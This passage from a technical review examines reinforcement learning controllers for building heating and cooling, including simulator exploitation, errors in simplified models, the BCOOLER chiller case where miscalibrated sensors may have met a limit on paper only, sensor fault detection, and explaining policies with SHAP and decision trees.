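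The guarantee covers only the direction of the effect, and the model learns the size from data. If the model overestimates the cooling power by 30%, a policy will plan too little cooling. The model also does not predict how much electricity the equipment needs to deliver that cooling, so this requires a separate model, which has its own errors. The network can still respond wrongly to sunshine, because its structure does not force the predicted room temperature to rise with more sun.

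Even the sign depends on the coefficients staying positive, which Di Natale and colleagues did not enforce during training. The coefficients stayed positive in all their runs, but the researchers warn that training from unrealistic starting values does not always produce physically sensible ones. An auditor can check the coefficients in a minute, which is an advantage over an ordinary network.

Physical consistency did not reduce accuracy over long forecasts. Three days ahead, the physically consistent model's average error was 0.88°C, compared with 1.48°C for a simple physical model that treats the room as a store of heat behind insulating walls. The simple model was more accurate one hour ahead, with an average error of 0.19°C against 0.31°C.

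### The data centre that was always best cold

It can be hard to tell whether a policy has found a flaw in the simulator or a real effect. In February 2023, a user named Ricardo posted *2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* on Unmet Hours, a question-and-answer site for building energy modellers. He had applied reinforcement learning to a data centre in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. He reported that the best policy was always to choose the lowest available cooling setpoint, because the computers' power use fell by much more than the cooling equipment's rose. He asked whether the model was flawed, but the site lists no answers.

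The documentation of EnergyPlus explains how such a result can arise. For air-cooled servers, it calculates the processors' power as

$$P_{\text{CPU}} = P_{\text{design}} \times s \times f(\text{load},\, T_{\text{in}}),$$

where $s$ is the share of the equipment switched on and $T_{\text{in}}$ is the temperature of the air entering the servers. A second curve sets the airflow from the same two quantities, and a third sets the power of the servers' own fans from the airflow. Losses in the power supply depend on the total load. The person who builds the model supplies all of these curves, so server power falls in colder air only if the curves make it fall.

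Some fall in server power with colder air is physically reasonable, because hot chips leak more current and many servers speed up their fans in warm air. The size of the effect matters because servers use much more power than the equipment that cools them. Suppose that the servers draw 1,000 kW and the cooling 250 kW, and that lowering the setpoint by one degree raises the cooling power by 3%, or 7.5 kW. The colder air then saves 2.5 kW overall if server power falls by 1%, but wastes 2.5 kW if it falls by only 0.5%. A difference of half a percentage point per degree in the slope of the server power curve therefore moves the best setpoint from one end of its range to the other.

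The documentation does not give the coefficients in the data-centre file that Ricardo used, or say which measurements the form of the curves is based on. Another user, Eric Zhang, had asked about the measurements in *IT Equipment* in 2021 and also got no answer. It is therefore unclear whether the policy exploited the model. It did if the curves are too steep, or if someone fitted them to warmer air and the simulator extends them to colder air. But if real servers follow the curves at low temperatures, the policy found a real saving that the usual focus on cooling power would miss.

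One test would be to hold the servers' power constant in the simulator and train again. If the lowest setpoint is no longer best, the result depends on the curves, and the next step is to measure a few real servers at different air temperatures. The answer would also matter for *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018), which built IBM's public testbed on the same example file and reported 22% lower power consumption than with the built-in controller. Its reward included a temperature range, which discourages a policy from cooling without limit. The software also reads the power of the computers and the cooling equipment separately, so anyone repeating the experiment can see where a saving comes from.

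### A July day in California

An extreme strategy can also be correct in the simulator but provide little information about the building. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (Li and Zhang, June 2026) used sbsim, the simulator in the Smart Buildings Control Suite, to model a two-storey office with 126 zones in Mountain View, California, on 6 July 2023, when it was 15 to 20°C outside. The controller sets the temperatures of the supply air and of the hot water that reheats it.

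They compared the existing schedule with policies trained by SAC and with a trivial rule that keeps both settings at their lowest values all day:

| Controller | Cost for the day |
|---|---|
| Existing schedule | $41.27 |
| SAC, starting with data from the schedule | $37.18 |
| SAC, starting with no data | $35.57 |
| Lowest settings all day | $35.51 |

No controller in the table violated the comfort limits. Sunlight and the heat stored in the building kept the rooms warm enough, so heating the water further was a waste. At the lowest settings, gas cost 7 cents and electricity cost $35.44, mainly for fans and pumps that the controller could not switch off. Letting the water be 10°C cooler saved only another 3 cents.

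The old controller's data kept SAC from finding this. SAC learns from a store of past experience, which the standard set-up first fills with five days (1,440 steps) of data from the schedule. During working hours the schedule heated the water to 77°C, although the lowest setting, 37°C, would have been enough. Li and Zhang argue that these examples biased the policy towards hot water. SAC also rewards some randomness in its actions, which makes it harder to settle at the edge of the permitted range. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, but the effect is large. Starting with an empty store saved $1.61, while changing the observations or the reward weights usually moved the cost by less than 25 cents.

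BCOOLER's developers said they dropped their old controller's data because its settings were correlated. The problem with the Mountain View data was that it came from a building run in a consistently wasteful way.

Li and Zhang found another fault in the default set-up. For each five-minute step, the learning algorithm multiplies future rewards by 0.99 and the simulator multiplies them by another 0.9, giving a combined discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.891. This shortens the planning horizon, commonly measured as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, from 100 steps (8.3 hours) to about nine (46 minutes). Training with so short a horizon does little to encourage a policy that prepares a building for the afternoon. An auditor who saw no pre-cooling or pre-heating might wrongly conclude that the building would not benefit from it.

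Correcting the discount did not lower the cost on this day, when there was nothing to prepare for. With a larger comfort weight, the correction raised the cost to $38.49 because the policy began heating in advance. The longer horizon made the policy's behaviour stranger, since the building had met its comfort limits without that heating.

None of this shows what would happen in winter. A policy that has learned never to heat behaves the same as one that has learned to heat only when necessary on days that need no heating, but in January it would leave people cold. Li and Zhang expect the boiler to become essential where the outdoor air is more than 15 to 20°C below the indoor setpoint. The cheapest settings would then lie inside the permitted range, and the schedule's hot water settings might be close to them, so its data would do less harm. The developers had also calibrated the simulator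 on data from July, so its accuracy in cold weather would need to be checked separately.

Testing a policy on a later part of the year is only a partial check for simulator exploitation. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained SAC and DDPG on two weeks of July in the same simulated building, then tested them on two-week periods starting in August, September, October and November. Both beat the schedule in every period. But the schedule also lost to constant settings, which the researchers obtained by averaging the DDPG policy's settings over a week. They note that this suggests the schedule was inefficient, so much of the gain probably didn't require a policy that responds to conditions. Because training and testing used the same simulator, the tests also could not reveal a simulator error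 that was present in both the training and test periods.

### How accurate a simulator has to be

*How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, suggests that a simulator doesn't have to be very precise to be safe to train on. Matthew Kerr and Bianca Howard made four EnergyPlus models of one test house, varying the insulation and air leakage so that the rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. They trained a controller on each model and then ran the controllers in the real house. The controllers had learned different strategies, but all of them kept the temperature within 1°C of the setpoint.

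Feedback probably explains most of this. A controller that overestimates the house's heat loss will warm it a little too quickly, then stop when the thermometer reaches the setpoint. Feedback does not correct a forecast of energy use. If a house loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors and the model assumes 130, lowering the setpoint by one degree will save 100 watts, but the model will predict a saving of 130. Holding a steady temperature is also an easy test, since an ordinary thermostat can often do it.

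The real house stored more heat than in any of the models, which changed how quickly it responded to heating. This didn't harm temperature control, but the laboratory warns that model accuracy may matter more for tasks such as shifting energy use to cheaper hours.

Guo, Fu and colleagues tested a task of that kind, with an electricity price that varied through the day. After the failure with the fan, they extended the training data to three months and compared three simplified models: a physical model with three thermal resistances and two heat stores, a model that combined many decision trees, and a neural network. They trained controllers on each model and ran them for a week in the detailed simulation that stood in for the real building. For comparison, they trained a controller directly in the detailed simulation and ran a rule that held 24°C when people were present and 30°C otherwise.

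The model errors below are for random fan speeds. The final reward is from the best of six training runs, and the average reward covers all six runs over the course of training. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Average model error | Largest model error | Energy cost | Final reward, best run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | – | – | $7.16 | −747 | −747 |
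| Trained on physical model | 2.2°C | 5.7°C | $5.98 | −692 | −754 |
| Trained on decision trees | 1.6°C | 14.7°C | $5.63 | −640 | −1,747 |
| Trained on neural network | 2.6°C | 25.4°C | $5.65 | −662 | −1,378 |
| Trained in detailed simulation | – | – | $5.27 | −564 | −557 |

Each of the three simplified models produced at least one controller that beat the rule, by 7 to 14% on the reward, despite average model errors of around 2°C. Training in the detailed simulation improved the final reward by about 24%, so the model errors eliminated much of the possible gain. The learned controllers also lowered energy cost partly by allowing more discomfort, which rose from 2 degree-hours under the rule to between 9 and 12.

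The decision trees had the smallest average error of the three models but the worst average reward, more than twice as bad as the rule's. The physical model had the smallest maximum error, and the controllers trained on it were by far the most consistent. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the model responds steadily across all fan speeds. The other two models were badly wrong at low fan speeds, and penalizing electricity costs pushes a policy toward those speeds.

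The best-run figures also reflect a selection effect. Guo and colleagues identified the best of six runs by testing the controllers in the simulation that stood in for the real building. An owner who trained six controllers on a simplified model would have to choose one before knowing how any of them performed in the building, and the controller that scored best on the model might be the one that had exploited it most.

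## When a sensor is out of calibration

A model can predict every reading correctly and still mislead a controller if a sensor is wrong. This may have happened in one of the improvements that Luo and colleagues say BCOOLER discovered. BCOOLER gave a chiller a setpoint of 47°F even though the water going to the building had to stay at or below 45°F.

Each chiller has a temperature sensor at its outlet, and its feedback loop adjusts the compressor until that sensor reads the setpoint. All the chillers feed a common pipe, where a shared sensor measures the water on its way to the building. The 45°F limit applied to the shared sensor, but the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher, so a chiller setpoint of 45°F gave a shared reading of 43°F. Because warmer water saves compressor energy, BCOOLER raised the setpoint to 47°F, which brought the shared reading to the 45°F limit.

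Luo and colleagues describe this as correcting for sensors that had fallen out of calibration. That description is correct only if the chiller's sensor was the miscalibrated one.

### Two thermometers and one difference

Let $T$ be the true water temperature, and let $e_c$ and $e_s$ be the errors of the chiller's sensor and the shared sensor. The sensors read $T + e_c$ and $T + e_s$. Comparing them gives

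$$e_c - e_s = 2°\text{F},$$

but the true temperature when the shared sensor reads 45°F is $45 - e_s$, and the difference does not determine $e_s$.

| Source of the 2°F difference | True temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True temperature at a 47°F setpoint | 45°F limit at the 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's sensor reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F | Met |
| Chiller's sensor reads 1°F high, shared sensor 1°F low | 44°F | 46°F | Broken by 1°F |
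| Shared sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F | Broken by 2°F |

In every row, the shared sensor reads 43°F at the lower setpoint and 45°F at the higher one.

The middle row could occur even in a well-maintained plant. A maintenance specification on the Canadian government's procurement site, CanadaBuys (2019), allows an error of 1°F in the main supply water sensor and calls for a check every two years. Two sensors that meet this standard can differ by 2°F, and between checks an error can last far longer than BCOOLER's three-month trials.

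BCOOLER's training could not distinguish between the three rows. Its networks forecast the shared sensor's reading, and the forecast was right in every row because a setpoint of 47°F did lead to a reading of 45°F. The ten networks would not be expected to disagree either, since they were all trained on data from the same sensor. Other readings, such as flows and return temperatures, may have helped reveal the true temperature, but neither the reward nor the constraints encouraged the program to use them.

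The energy meter can't show which sensor is wrong either, because raising the setpoint makes the water 2°F warmer and saves compressor power whichever one it is. The saving would be about 3% at the rate Zhao and colleagues found in their Brisbane plant. The same setpoint and metered saving could therefore result from a sound use of physics or from a sensor error.

A calibration error is the most likely explanation for the difference between the two sensors. Luo and colleagues point out that even perfectly calibrated sensors may differ because they are in slightly different places. But cold water normally warms as it flows through a pipe, which would make the shared reading warmer than the chiller's, and here it was colder. Another chiller making colder water could lower the shared reading, but not when one chiller runs alone.

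Some evidence suggests that the chillers' sensors were out of calibration. In a plot of sensor drift from the project, the relation between the chiller and shared readings changes abruptly when the chillers' sensors were calibrated. However, Luo and colleagues do not say whether the plot shows the chiller with the 47°F setpoint, and they do not report checking the shared sensor against a reference thermometer.

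### Finding the faulty sensor

The most direct check is to put an accurate thermometer in the water. Under the *Code on Periodic Energy Audit of Building Cooling Systems* (2023) from Singapore's Building and Construction Authority, an auditor inserts a calibrated sensor, with an uncertainty of at most 0.05°C, into a spare test opening in the pipe and takes at least 20 pairs of readings. The average difference from the plant's sensor, ignoring sign, must not exceed 0.07°C. BCOOLER's 2°F (1.1°C) is about 16 times that tolerance. If the shared sensor had passed this test, the water would have been at 45°F and the setpoint would have been sound.

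Operators can check the sensors without new equipment by running one chiller alone and comparing its sensor with the shared one, since all the water in the common pipe then comes from that chiller. A single comparison shows only how far the two sensors differ, but repeating it for each chiller can show which sensor is wrong. If one chiller's sensor reads 2°F above the shared sensor and the other two match the shared sensor, the first chiller's sensor is probably wrong, but if all three read 2°F above the shared sensor, the shared sensor is probably wrong.

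Suppose each chiller's sensor has a 10% chance of reading 2°F high, the shared sensor has a 10% chance of reading 2°F low, and the errors are independent. If all three chillers' sensors read 2°F above the shared one, the probability that only the shared sensor is wrong is $0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.0729$, while the probability that only the three chillers' sensors are wrong is $0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0009$. The first explanation is therefore 81 times as likely as the second. The ratio would be much lower if one technician had calibrated all three chillers' sensors against the same faulty reference.

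A heat balance uses conservation of energy. The heat leaving through the condenser must equal the heat taken from the chilled water plus the compressor's power. Suppose 1,200 gallons of water a minute return to the chiller at 57°F. Cooling this water to 45°F removes 600 tons of heat, and cooling it to 47°F removes 500. The compressor draws 300 kW, which adds about 85 tons. If condenser-side measurements show 585 tons leaving, the balance is exact for 47°F and off by 17% for 45°F, so the shared sensor is reading low.

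The Building and Construction Authority requires the balance to agree within 5% for at least 80% of the readings taken during a week's normal operating hours. In this example, 5% corresponds to an error of about 0.6°F in the supply temperature. A heat balance can therefore reveal a 2°F error but may miss a 0.5°F error.

The heat balance also depends on the flow meters and the other thermometers. If the return sensor and the shared supply sensor both read 2°F low, the difference between them is still correct, so the balance agrees even though the supply water is too warm. Technicians can compare those two sensors by circulating water with the compressor off. *Calorimetric Power Measurements in the EAST ECRH System* (2017), from a fusion laboratory, used the same principle. When no heat enters the water, the inlet and outlet should be at the same temperature, so a steady gap between their readings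 is sensor error. This test cannot reveal an error that both sensors share.

Software can check sensors for faults continuously, but feedback control makes the faults harder to detect. Chahine and Noura (2026), in *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination*, explain that a control loop brings a biased sensor's reading back to its setpoint, so the reading looks normal and the disturbance appears in other sensors. In BCOOLER's plant, both suspect readings could look normal because the chiller's loop held its own sensor's reading at 47°F and BCOOLER held the shared sensor's reading near 45°F.

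Chahine and Noura propose predicting each temperature from the other sensors and comparing the prediction with the reading. In simulated air handlers whose supply air sensors were off by 2 or 4°C, the method detected the faults almost perfectly and ranked the biased sensor first or second among the possible sources. *A labeled dataset for building HVAC systems* includes a chiller whose outlet sensor is off by 1 or 2°C in either direction, so developers could try such methods on nearly the same fault as BCOOLER's.

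These methods need records from a period when the sensors were accurate. If the 2°F offset was already present when the records began, a model trained on them would treat it as normal. *A Multi-Gradient-Descent-Integrated Physics-Informed Autoencoder* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by building the chiller's heat balance into the detector, since an old offset may still violate that balance. In tests on data from a data centre in Guangzhou, with artificial faults added to the readings, the detector found about 20% more of the faults on average than detectors of the same general type. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that any method that reconstructs a faulty reading from accurate ones also needs some redundancy among the sensors.

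### The day someone recalibrates

Suppose a technician corrects the faulty sensor while the chiller's setpoint is still 47°F. If the chiller's sensor was reading high, the chiller had been making 45°F water at this setpoint. After the correction it makes 47°F water, so the repair causes a violation of the limit. If the shared sensor was reading low, the water was already at 47°F and stays there, so the repair only reveals an existing violation.

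In both cases, the chiller's sensor and the shared sensor now read 47°F. BCOOLER automatically returned control to the hand-written rules if it broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount, so it might have lost control of the plant on the day the sensors began to agree. An operator could easily conclude that the calibration had caused the problem.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in how a program observes a system from changes in how the system responds to actions. Correcting the shared sensor changes only what the program observes. Correcting the chiller's sensor also changes how the system responds, because the chiller's feedback loop uses that sensor. The same setpoint then produces water at a different temperature.

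Either way, the networks' training data are out of date. BCOOLER's daily retraining corrects this only slowly, because the networks also keep learning from the old data. Suppose that the networks have learned from 30 days of old data and simply average the old and new relations between setpoint and shared reading. After $n$ new days, their estimate of the offset is still

$$2 \times \frac{30}{30+n}\ °\text{F}.$$

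The program would make the water 1.6°F too warm after a week and 1°F too warm after a month. This estimate is pessimistic because a network that receives both sensors' readings can learn that the old relation holds when the readings differ by 2°F and the new one holds when they agree.

Developers can avoid most of the delay by correcting the old data, if the technician wrote down the error before removing it. If the shared sensor was 2°F low, they should add 2°F to its past readings. If the chiller's sensor was 2°F high, they should subtract 2°F from its past readings and setpoints, because an old setpoint of 47°F produced water at the same temperature as a new setpoint of 45°F. A constant correction is wrong for the earlier data if the sensor drifted gradually.

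*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, a controller that learns faster. It is a group of networks, each of which sees a different random part of the sensor data, and it updates itself after every step, guided by the group's combined action. In simulated control tasks, it recovered close to its original performance after a sensor shift, while groups whose members saw all the data did not recover. In a building, such a controller might cope well when a sensor is recalibrated. But if it had learned to keep a drifting sensor's reading within a limit, it could also follow the drift so smoothly that nobody noticed the water getting warmer.

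### Satisfying a measurement and satisfying its purpose

BCOOLER had to keep the sensor reading, $T + e_s$, at or below 45, whereas the manager presumably wanted the water temperature, $T$, at or below 45. Meeting the limit on the reading guarantees that the water meets it too only if the shared sensor does not read low. If the sensor may read low by up to $m$ degrees, the program has to keep the reading at or below $45 - m$.

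This margin uses energy. With a sensor that may be 1°F off, the limit on the reading would have to be 44°F. At the Brisbane rate, making the water 1°F colder would add about 5 kW to a chiller that draws 300 kW. A sensor that had just passed the Singapore test would need a margin of only about 0.2°F, which would add about 1 kW. Besides giving protection, calibration would therefore save roughly 4 kW for as long as the sensor stays accurate.

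Hand-written rules can leave enough margin that sensor errors go unnoticed. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis Method for AHU* distinguishes sensors used for control from those used only for monitoring. An error in a monitoring sensor affects only its own reading. The chillers' control loops did not use the shared sensor, so with a fixed chiller setpoint of 45°F, a shared sensor that read 2°F low would have done no harm. Once BCOOLER chose the setpoint by forecasting the shared sensor's reading, the same error could make the water too warm. The sensors that define a learned policy's constraints therefore need checking before the policy takes over, even if they have caused no trouble for years.

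A house can have the same weakness. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a field test in which the learning controller read the indoor temperature from a sensor in the return air duct and sent setpoints to the heat pump's thermostat, on the assumption that the heat pump would follow them accurately. If the thermostat in such a house relied on a different sensor, which read 1°C higher than the one in the duct, the heat pump would stop too early. The house would then use less energy than predicted because it was colder than intended, and an audit that checked only energy use would count this as a success.

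Some sensor errors do little harm. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones in which a simple controller increased ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reached 1,000 parts per million, and compared it with an identical controller that received the true level. Even at eight times the normal drift, only 7% of their decisions differed, and the share of time above 1,000 parts per million differed by about 0.2 percentage points. Unnecessary and missed increases in ventilation partly cancelled out.

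That result does not apply to BCOOLER's case. The simulated drift went in both directions, and Saad Saoud warns that a constant offset, which always pushes the same way, may be more damaging. His controller also did not learn to take advantage of the readings. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) describes a learning controller, but one meant to handle short, intense attacks on the sensors as well as ordinary faults. Comparing readings with a forecast exposes sudden errors but misses a steady offset, because the forecast comes to include it.

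Whether BCOOLER's setpoint was acceptable may depend on where the 45°F limit came from as well as on the true water temperature. If a designer calculated that the cooling coils needed water at 45°F to remove enough moisture from the air, 47°F water is too warm. But a manager might have learned from experience that complaints began when the shared sensor read more than 45°F. If the sensor had been reading 2°F low all that time, the limit already allowed for the error, and 47°F water was acceptable. Correcting the sensor without raising the limit to 47°F would then make the plant overcool the water. An auditor could tell these cases apart from a record of why the manager chose each limit and which sensor the choice relied on.

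## Explaining a learned policy with attributions and decision trees

An auditor who knows what a policy does can more easily find out whether a reward, a model or a sensor has made it behave wrongly. Reading the neural network helps little, because its decisions come from thousands of numbers that have no meaning individually. Manjavacas and colleagues, who ran a learned controller in an occupied house, call explainability a critical issue for the field and say that both operators and end users need it.

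An attribution splits a single decision into contributions from the policy's inputs, such as the load and the weather. A decision tree approximates the whole policy with if-then rules. Both methods need only the policy's inputs and the settings it produces, so they also work for a search like BCOOLER's.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

SHAP, a common attribution method, divides a policy's output among its inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players.

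Suppose a policy sets the condenser water temperature from two inputs, the wet-bulb temperature and the load. In typical conditions of 65°F and 500 tons, it chooses 75°F. This afternoon the conditions are 55°F and 800 tons, and it chooses 62°F. To explain the 13°F difference, the auditor also runs the policy on the two mixed cases:

| Wet-bulb temperature | Setpoint at 500 tons | Setpoint at 800 tons |
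|---|---|---|
| 65°F | 75°F | 73°F |
| 55°F | 68°F | 62°F |

Lowering the wet-bulb temperature takes 7°F off the setpoint if the load is still 500 tons, but 11°F if the load has already risen to 800. The Shapley value is the average, so the wet-bulb temperature accounts for 9°F. Raising the load takes off 2°F or 6°F, depending on the order, so the load accounts for 4°F. Together they make up the 13°F. If $x$ stands for current values and $b$ for typical ones, the share of input 1 is

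$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,b_2)-f(b_1,b_2)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[f(x_1,x_2)-f(b_1,x_2)\bigr].$$

With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could change. A policy with 36 inputs has about 69 billion combinations of current and typical values, so programs evaluate only a sample of them, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The programs also usually average over many typical situations instead of one.

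The shares depend on which conditions the auditor treats as typical. If the auditor compares this afternoon with a quieter hour of the same cool day, at 55°F and 500 tons, the wet-bulb temperature's share is zero and the load's is 6°F, although the policy is the same. A share near zero may mean only that the input was near its typical value. The mixed cases can also combine values that never occur together, such as a July temperature and a January load. The network's output in such a case may be arbitrary, but it still affects the shares.

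### What switched on a factory's chiller

*Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization* (Stobert, Lademann and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to a policy controlling a simulation of a real metal-processing factory's cooling system. One water circuit passes the factory's heat through two heat exchangers to a cooling-tower circuit, without a compressor. A colder circuit uses two chillers, which also send their heat to the towers. Every two minutes, the policy received 36 inputs and chose 13 settings: eleven on-off switches for towers, pumps and chillers, and two valve positions. Compared with hand-written rules, it cut energy costs by 29% in the training year and 15.7% in the following year.

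Stobert and colleagues explained the policy's decisions on one hot September day from the training year, when it saved 40%, focusing on when it switched on the second chiller. The temperature of the water returning from the factory's processes had the most influence. Counterintuitively, warmer return water made the policy less likely to start the chiller. The researchers say this effect depended on the temperature of the tower water entering the heat exchanger. When the process water was warm and the tower water was cool, heat flowed easily between them. When the temperature difference shrank, the policy switched on the chiller. They describe this as a preference for free cooling that emerged from training.

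This is a sensible strategy, but the attributions alone do not show that the policy follows it, because several influential inputs, including whether a particular cooling tower was running, result from the policy's own earlier decisions. An auditor could test the interpretation by raising only the tower water temperature in the simulator and checking whether the chiller starts sooner.

Electricity price, outdoor temperature and humidity were among the least influential inputs, for this chiller and for the rest of the system. The weak influence of the weather makes sense because the temperature of the tower water already reflects outdoor conditions. It is more surprising that price had so little influence, because the policy's reward included energy costs.

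An auditor should ask whether the price was unusual on the day in question. SHAP compared that day with a sample from the whole year, so an average price would get a small attribution even if the policy responded strongly to extreme prices. The auditor should also ask whether the plant could have used the price information. If a plant cannot store cooling, the settings that use the least electricity are also the cheapest at any positive price. Price then matters only when the policy has to balance electricity against another term in the reward, such as the penalty for switching machines. The factory's tower circuit has two water tanks, so its ability to respond to price depends partly on how much cooling they can hold.

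If the price did vary and the plant could store a useful amount of cooling, the policy may have failed to learn to respond to price. One test is to hold the other 35 inputs fixed, move the price from its lowest to its highest value of the year, and count how many decisions change. Another is to check whether model predictive control saves money on the same task by shifting cooling to cheap hours.

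In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), Butt, Huang and colleagues instead measured an input's importance by removing it and retraining the policy. Their policies controlled a battery in an office building with solar panels. Removing the price cut the best policy's gain from €568 to €31, as one would expect for a battery. But the same change raised the gain of a policy trained with another algorithm from €223 to €310. Humidity should matter little to a battery, yet removing it cut the best policy's gain to about €33. Butt and colleagues tuned the random seed along with other settings, so some of these differences may reflect luck in training.

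They also reject SHAP for reinforcement learning, arguing that its attributions are unstable because a policy's decisions form a sequence. The objection is too broad for finding out which inputs moved one setpoint. It is a fair warning against using SHAP to explain why a decision helps later, since the calculation doesn't account for what happens after the decision. In a study of industrial compressed air, *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) combined SHAP with sensitivity and perturbation tests, which is safer than relying on SHAP alone.

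### Fitting a tree to a policy's choices

An attribution shows which inputs mattered but does not give a rule that anyone could run. A decision tree does. The usual procedure, called CART, is short:

1. Run the policy and record its inputs and its chosen setting at every step.
2. For each input and each possible threshold, split the records into two groups and measure how much the settings vary within them.
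3. Keep the split that leaves the least variation.
4. Repeat within each group until the tree reaches a set depth or the groups become too small.
5. Give each final group, or leaf, the average of its settings.

For numerical settings, the measure of variation is the sum of squared differences from each group's average. Suppose a policy chose chilled water at 12, 11, 7 and 6°C when the outdoor temperature was 20, 22, 28 and 30°C. Before any split, the average is 9°C and the sum is 26. Splitting at 25°C outdoors gives averages of 11.5°C and 6.5°C and reduces the sum to 1, while splitting off only the first or last record leaves a sum of 14. The first split is therefore at 25°C. For on-off decisions, the procedure instead chooses splits that produce groups in which nearly all the decisions are the same.

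Fidelity measures how closely the tree matches the policy, either as the share of identical choices or as the average difference between settings. Lost performance requires running the tree in the policy's place and comparing the results. A useful way to express it is the share of the policy's improvement that survives,

$$\frac{J_{\text{tree}} - J_{\text{baseline}}}{J_{\text{policy}} - J_{\text{baseline}}},$$

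where $J$ is a result such as energy use.

How often a decision tree matches the original controller's choices and how well it performs can differ widely. *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis* (Razzano, Brandi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of smart windows in which the extracted rules matched only 60 to 65% of the original controller's choices but performed within about 1% of it. Mismatches do little harm when two settings are almost equally good. In other cases, a single mistake can take the plant into conditions that the policy never encountered and for which the tree has no training examples.

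A high-fidelity tree can also be uninformative. Most of the candidate settings BCOOLER considered were close to the current ones, so a tree that received the current settings as inputs could match most of BCOOLER's choices with the rule "change nothing". The auditor would learn more from a tree that predicts the changes, and should also leave out the choices BCOOLER made as experiments.

Stieger (2025), in *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used decision trees and attributions to find which sensors an existing HVAC policy needed. The policy based its decisions mainly on carbon dioxide readings, which indicate how many people are present. A reduced model with over 70% fewer sensors behaved much like the original. Stieger had no access to the environment the policy controlled, so the reduced model's effect on energy use and comfort is unknown.

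### How much the trees lose

Cho and Park (2021), in *Explainable RL and Rule Reduction for Better Building Control*, studied a South Korean office building cooled by two chillers with ice storage and by 18 geothermal heat pumps. They trained a network for 500 rounds on 21 days of summer data, then extracted a decision tree from the last 50 rounds. The tree was at most four levels deep, with at least 100 records in each leaf. Over three further days, the existing control used 14,440 kWh of electricity, the network used 9,836 kWh (31.9% less) and the tree used 10,229 kWh (29.1% less).

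The existing control had not used the heat pumps at all on those days, while the network and the tree both moved a good part of the work to them. A simple tree can capture a change that large. The tree did less well on the reward, which also covered supplying enough cooling. The reward was 3.4 under the existing control, 27.5 under the network and 23.1 under the tree, so the tree kept 82% of the network's improvement.

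Razzano and colleagues studied the air handler of a simulated five-zone office in Turin. Every half hour, a network chose the chilled water temperature, the chilled water valve position and the amount of outdoor air. They fitted a separate decision tree to each setting, with 7, 9 and 6 rules respectively. The trees' average error was about 0.75°C for the water temperature, 6% of the range for the valve and 2% for the outdoor air damper.

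In the simulated July, energy use was 938 kWh with the network, 967 kWh with the trees, and 1,146 and 1,179 kWh with two standard sets of ASHRAE control sequences. Comfort was worse with the trees than with the network, with temperature violations adding up to 4.1°C rather than 0.6°C, but the standard sequences did worse still, at 14.8 and 9.9°C. Razzano and colleagues fitted the trees to the network's behaviour in July and tested them on the same July, with perfect weather forecasts, so the results don't show how well the rules would work in other weather.

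Their rules can be easy to read but still hard to interpret. When the supply air is below 13°C, the damper in the core zone is no more than 68% open and the forecast for two hours ahead is at least 19°C, the water temperature depends on the forecast for four hours ahead. If that forecast is above 23°C, the tree sets the water to 12.5°C, and otherwise to 11°C. A hotter forecast therefore leads to warmer water, the opposite of what many engineers would expect. Razzano and colleagues take the use of forecasts as a sign that the rules anticipate the weather. The forecast may instead stand in for the time of day, which the network received but which is not among the inputs they list for the trees.

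Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, tried to make small decision trees perform better. Their network chose among five power levels for a heat pump in a simulated house, using the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower comfort limit. Earlier differentiable decision tree methods grew every branch to the same depth and trained all the splits together. Van Puyvelde and colleagues instead add one split at a time, at the leaf whose outputs for the five levels differ most from the network's.

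They trained trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 splits on two months of data and tested them on 14 other days. Given enough splits, the uneven trees scored closer to the network than full trees of the same size did. The researchers plotted daily reward but didn't report how much energy was lost. They also assumed, reasonably, that a tree with fewer splits is easier to understand, but they didn't test this on people.

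Decision trees did much worse in the battery study. Butt and colleagues fitted a tree up to five levels deep to their best policy. The tree gained €29 over the existing control, compared with €568 for the network. Part of the loss probably came from limiting the tree to "charge", "idle" or "discharge", when the network could choose any charging current from −60 to +60 amperes. About 95% of the gain came from something the tree's rules leave out, even though they look sensible, such as discharging when the battery is more than 90% full. Butt and colleagues conclude that the trees cannot replace the network, though this one could replace the existing control if the owner wanted transparent rules.

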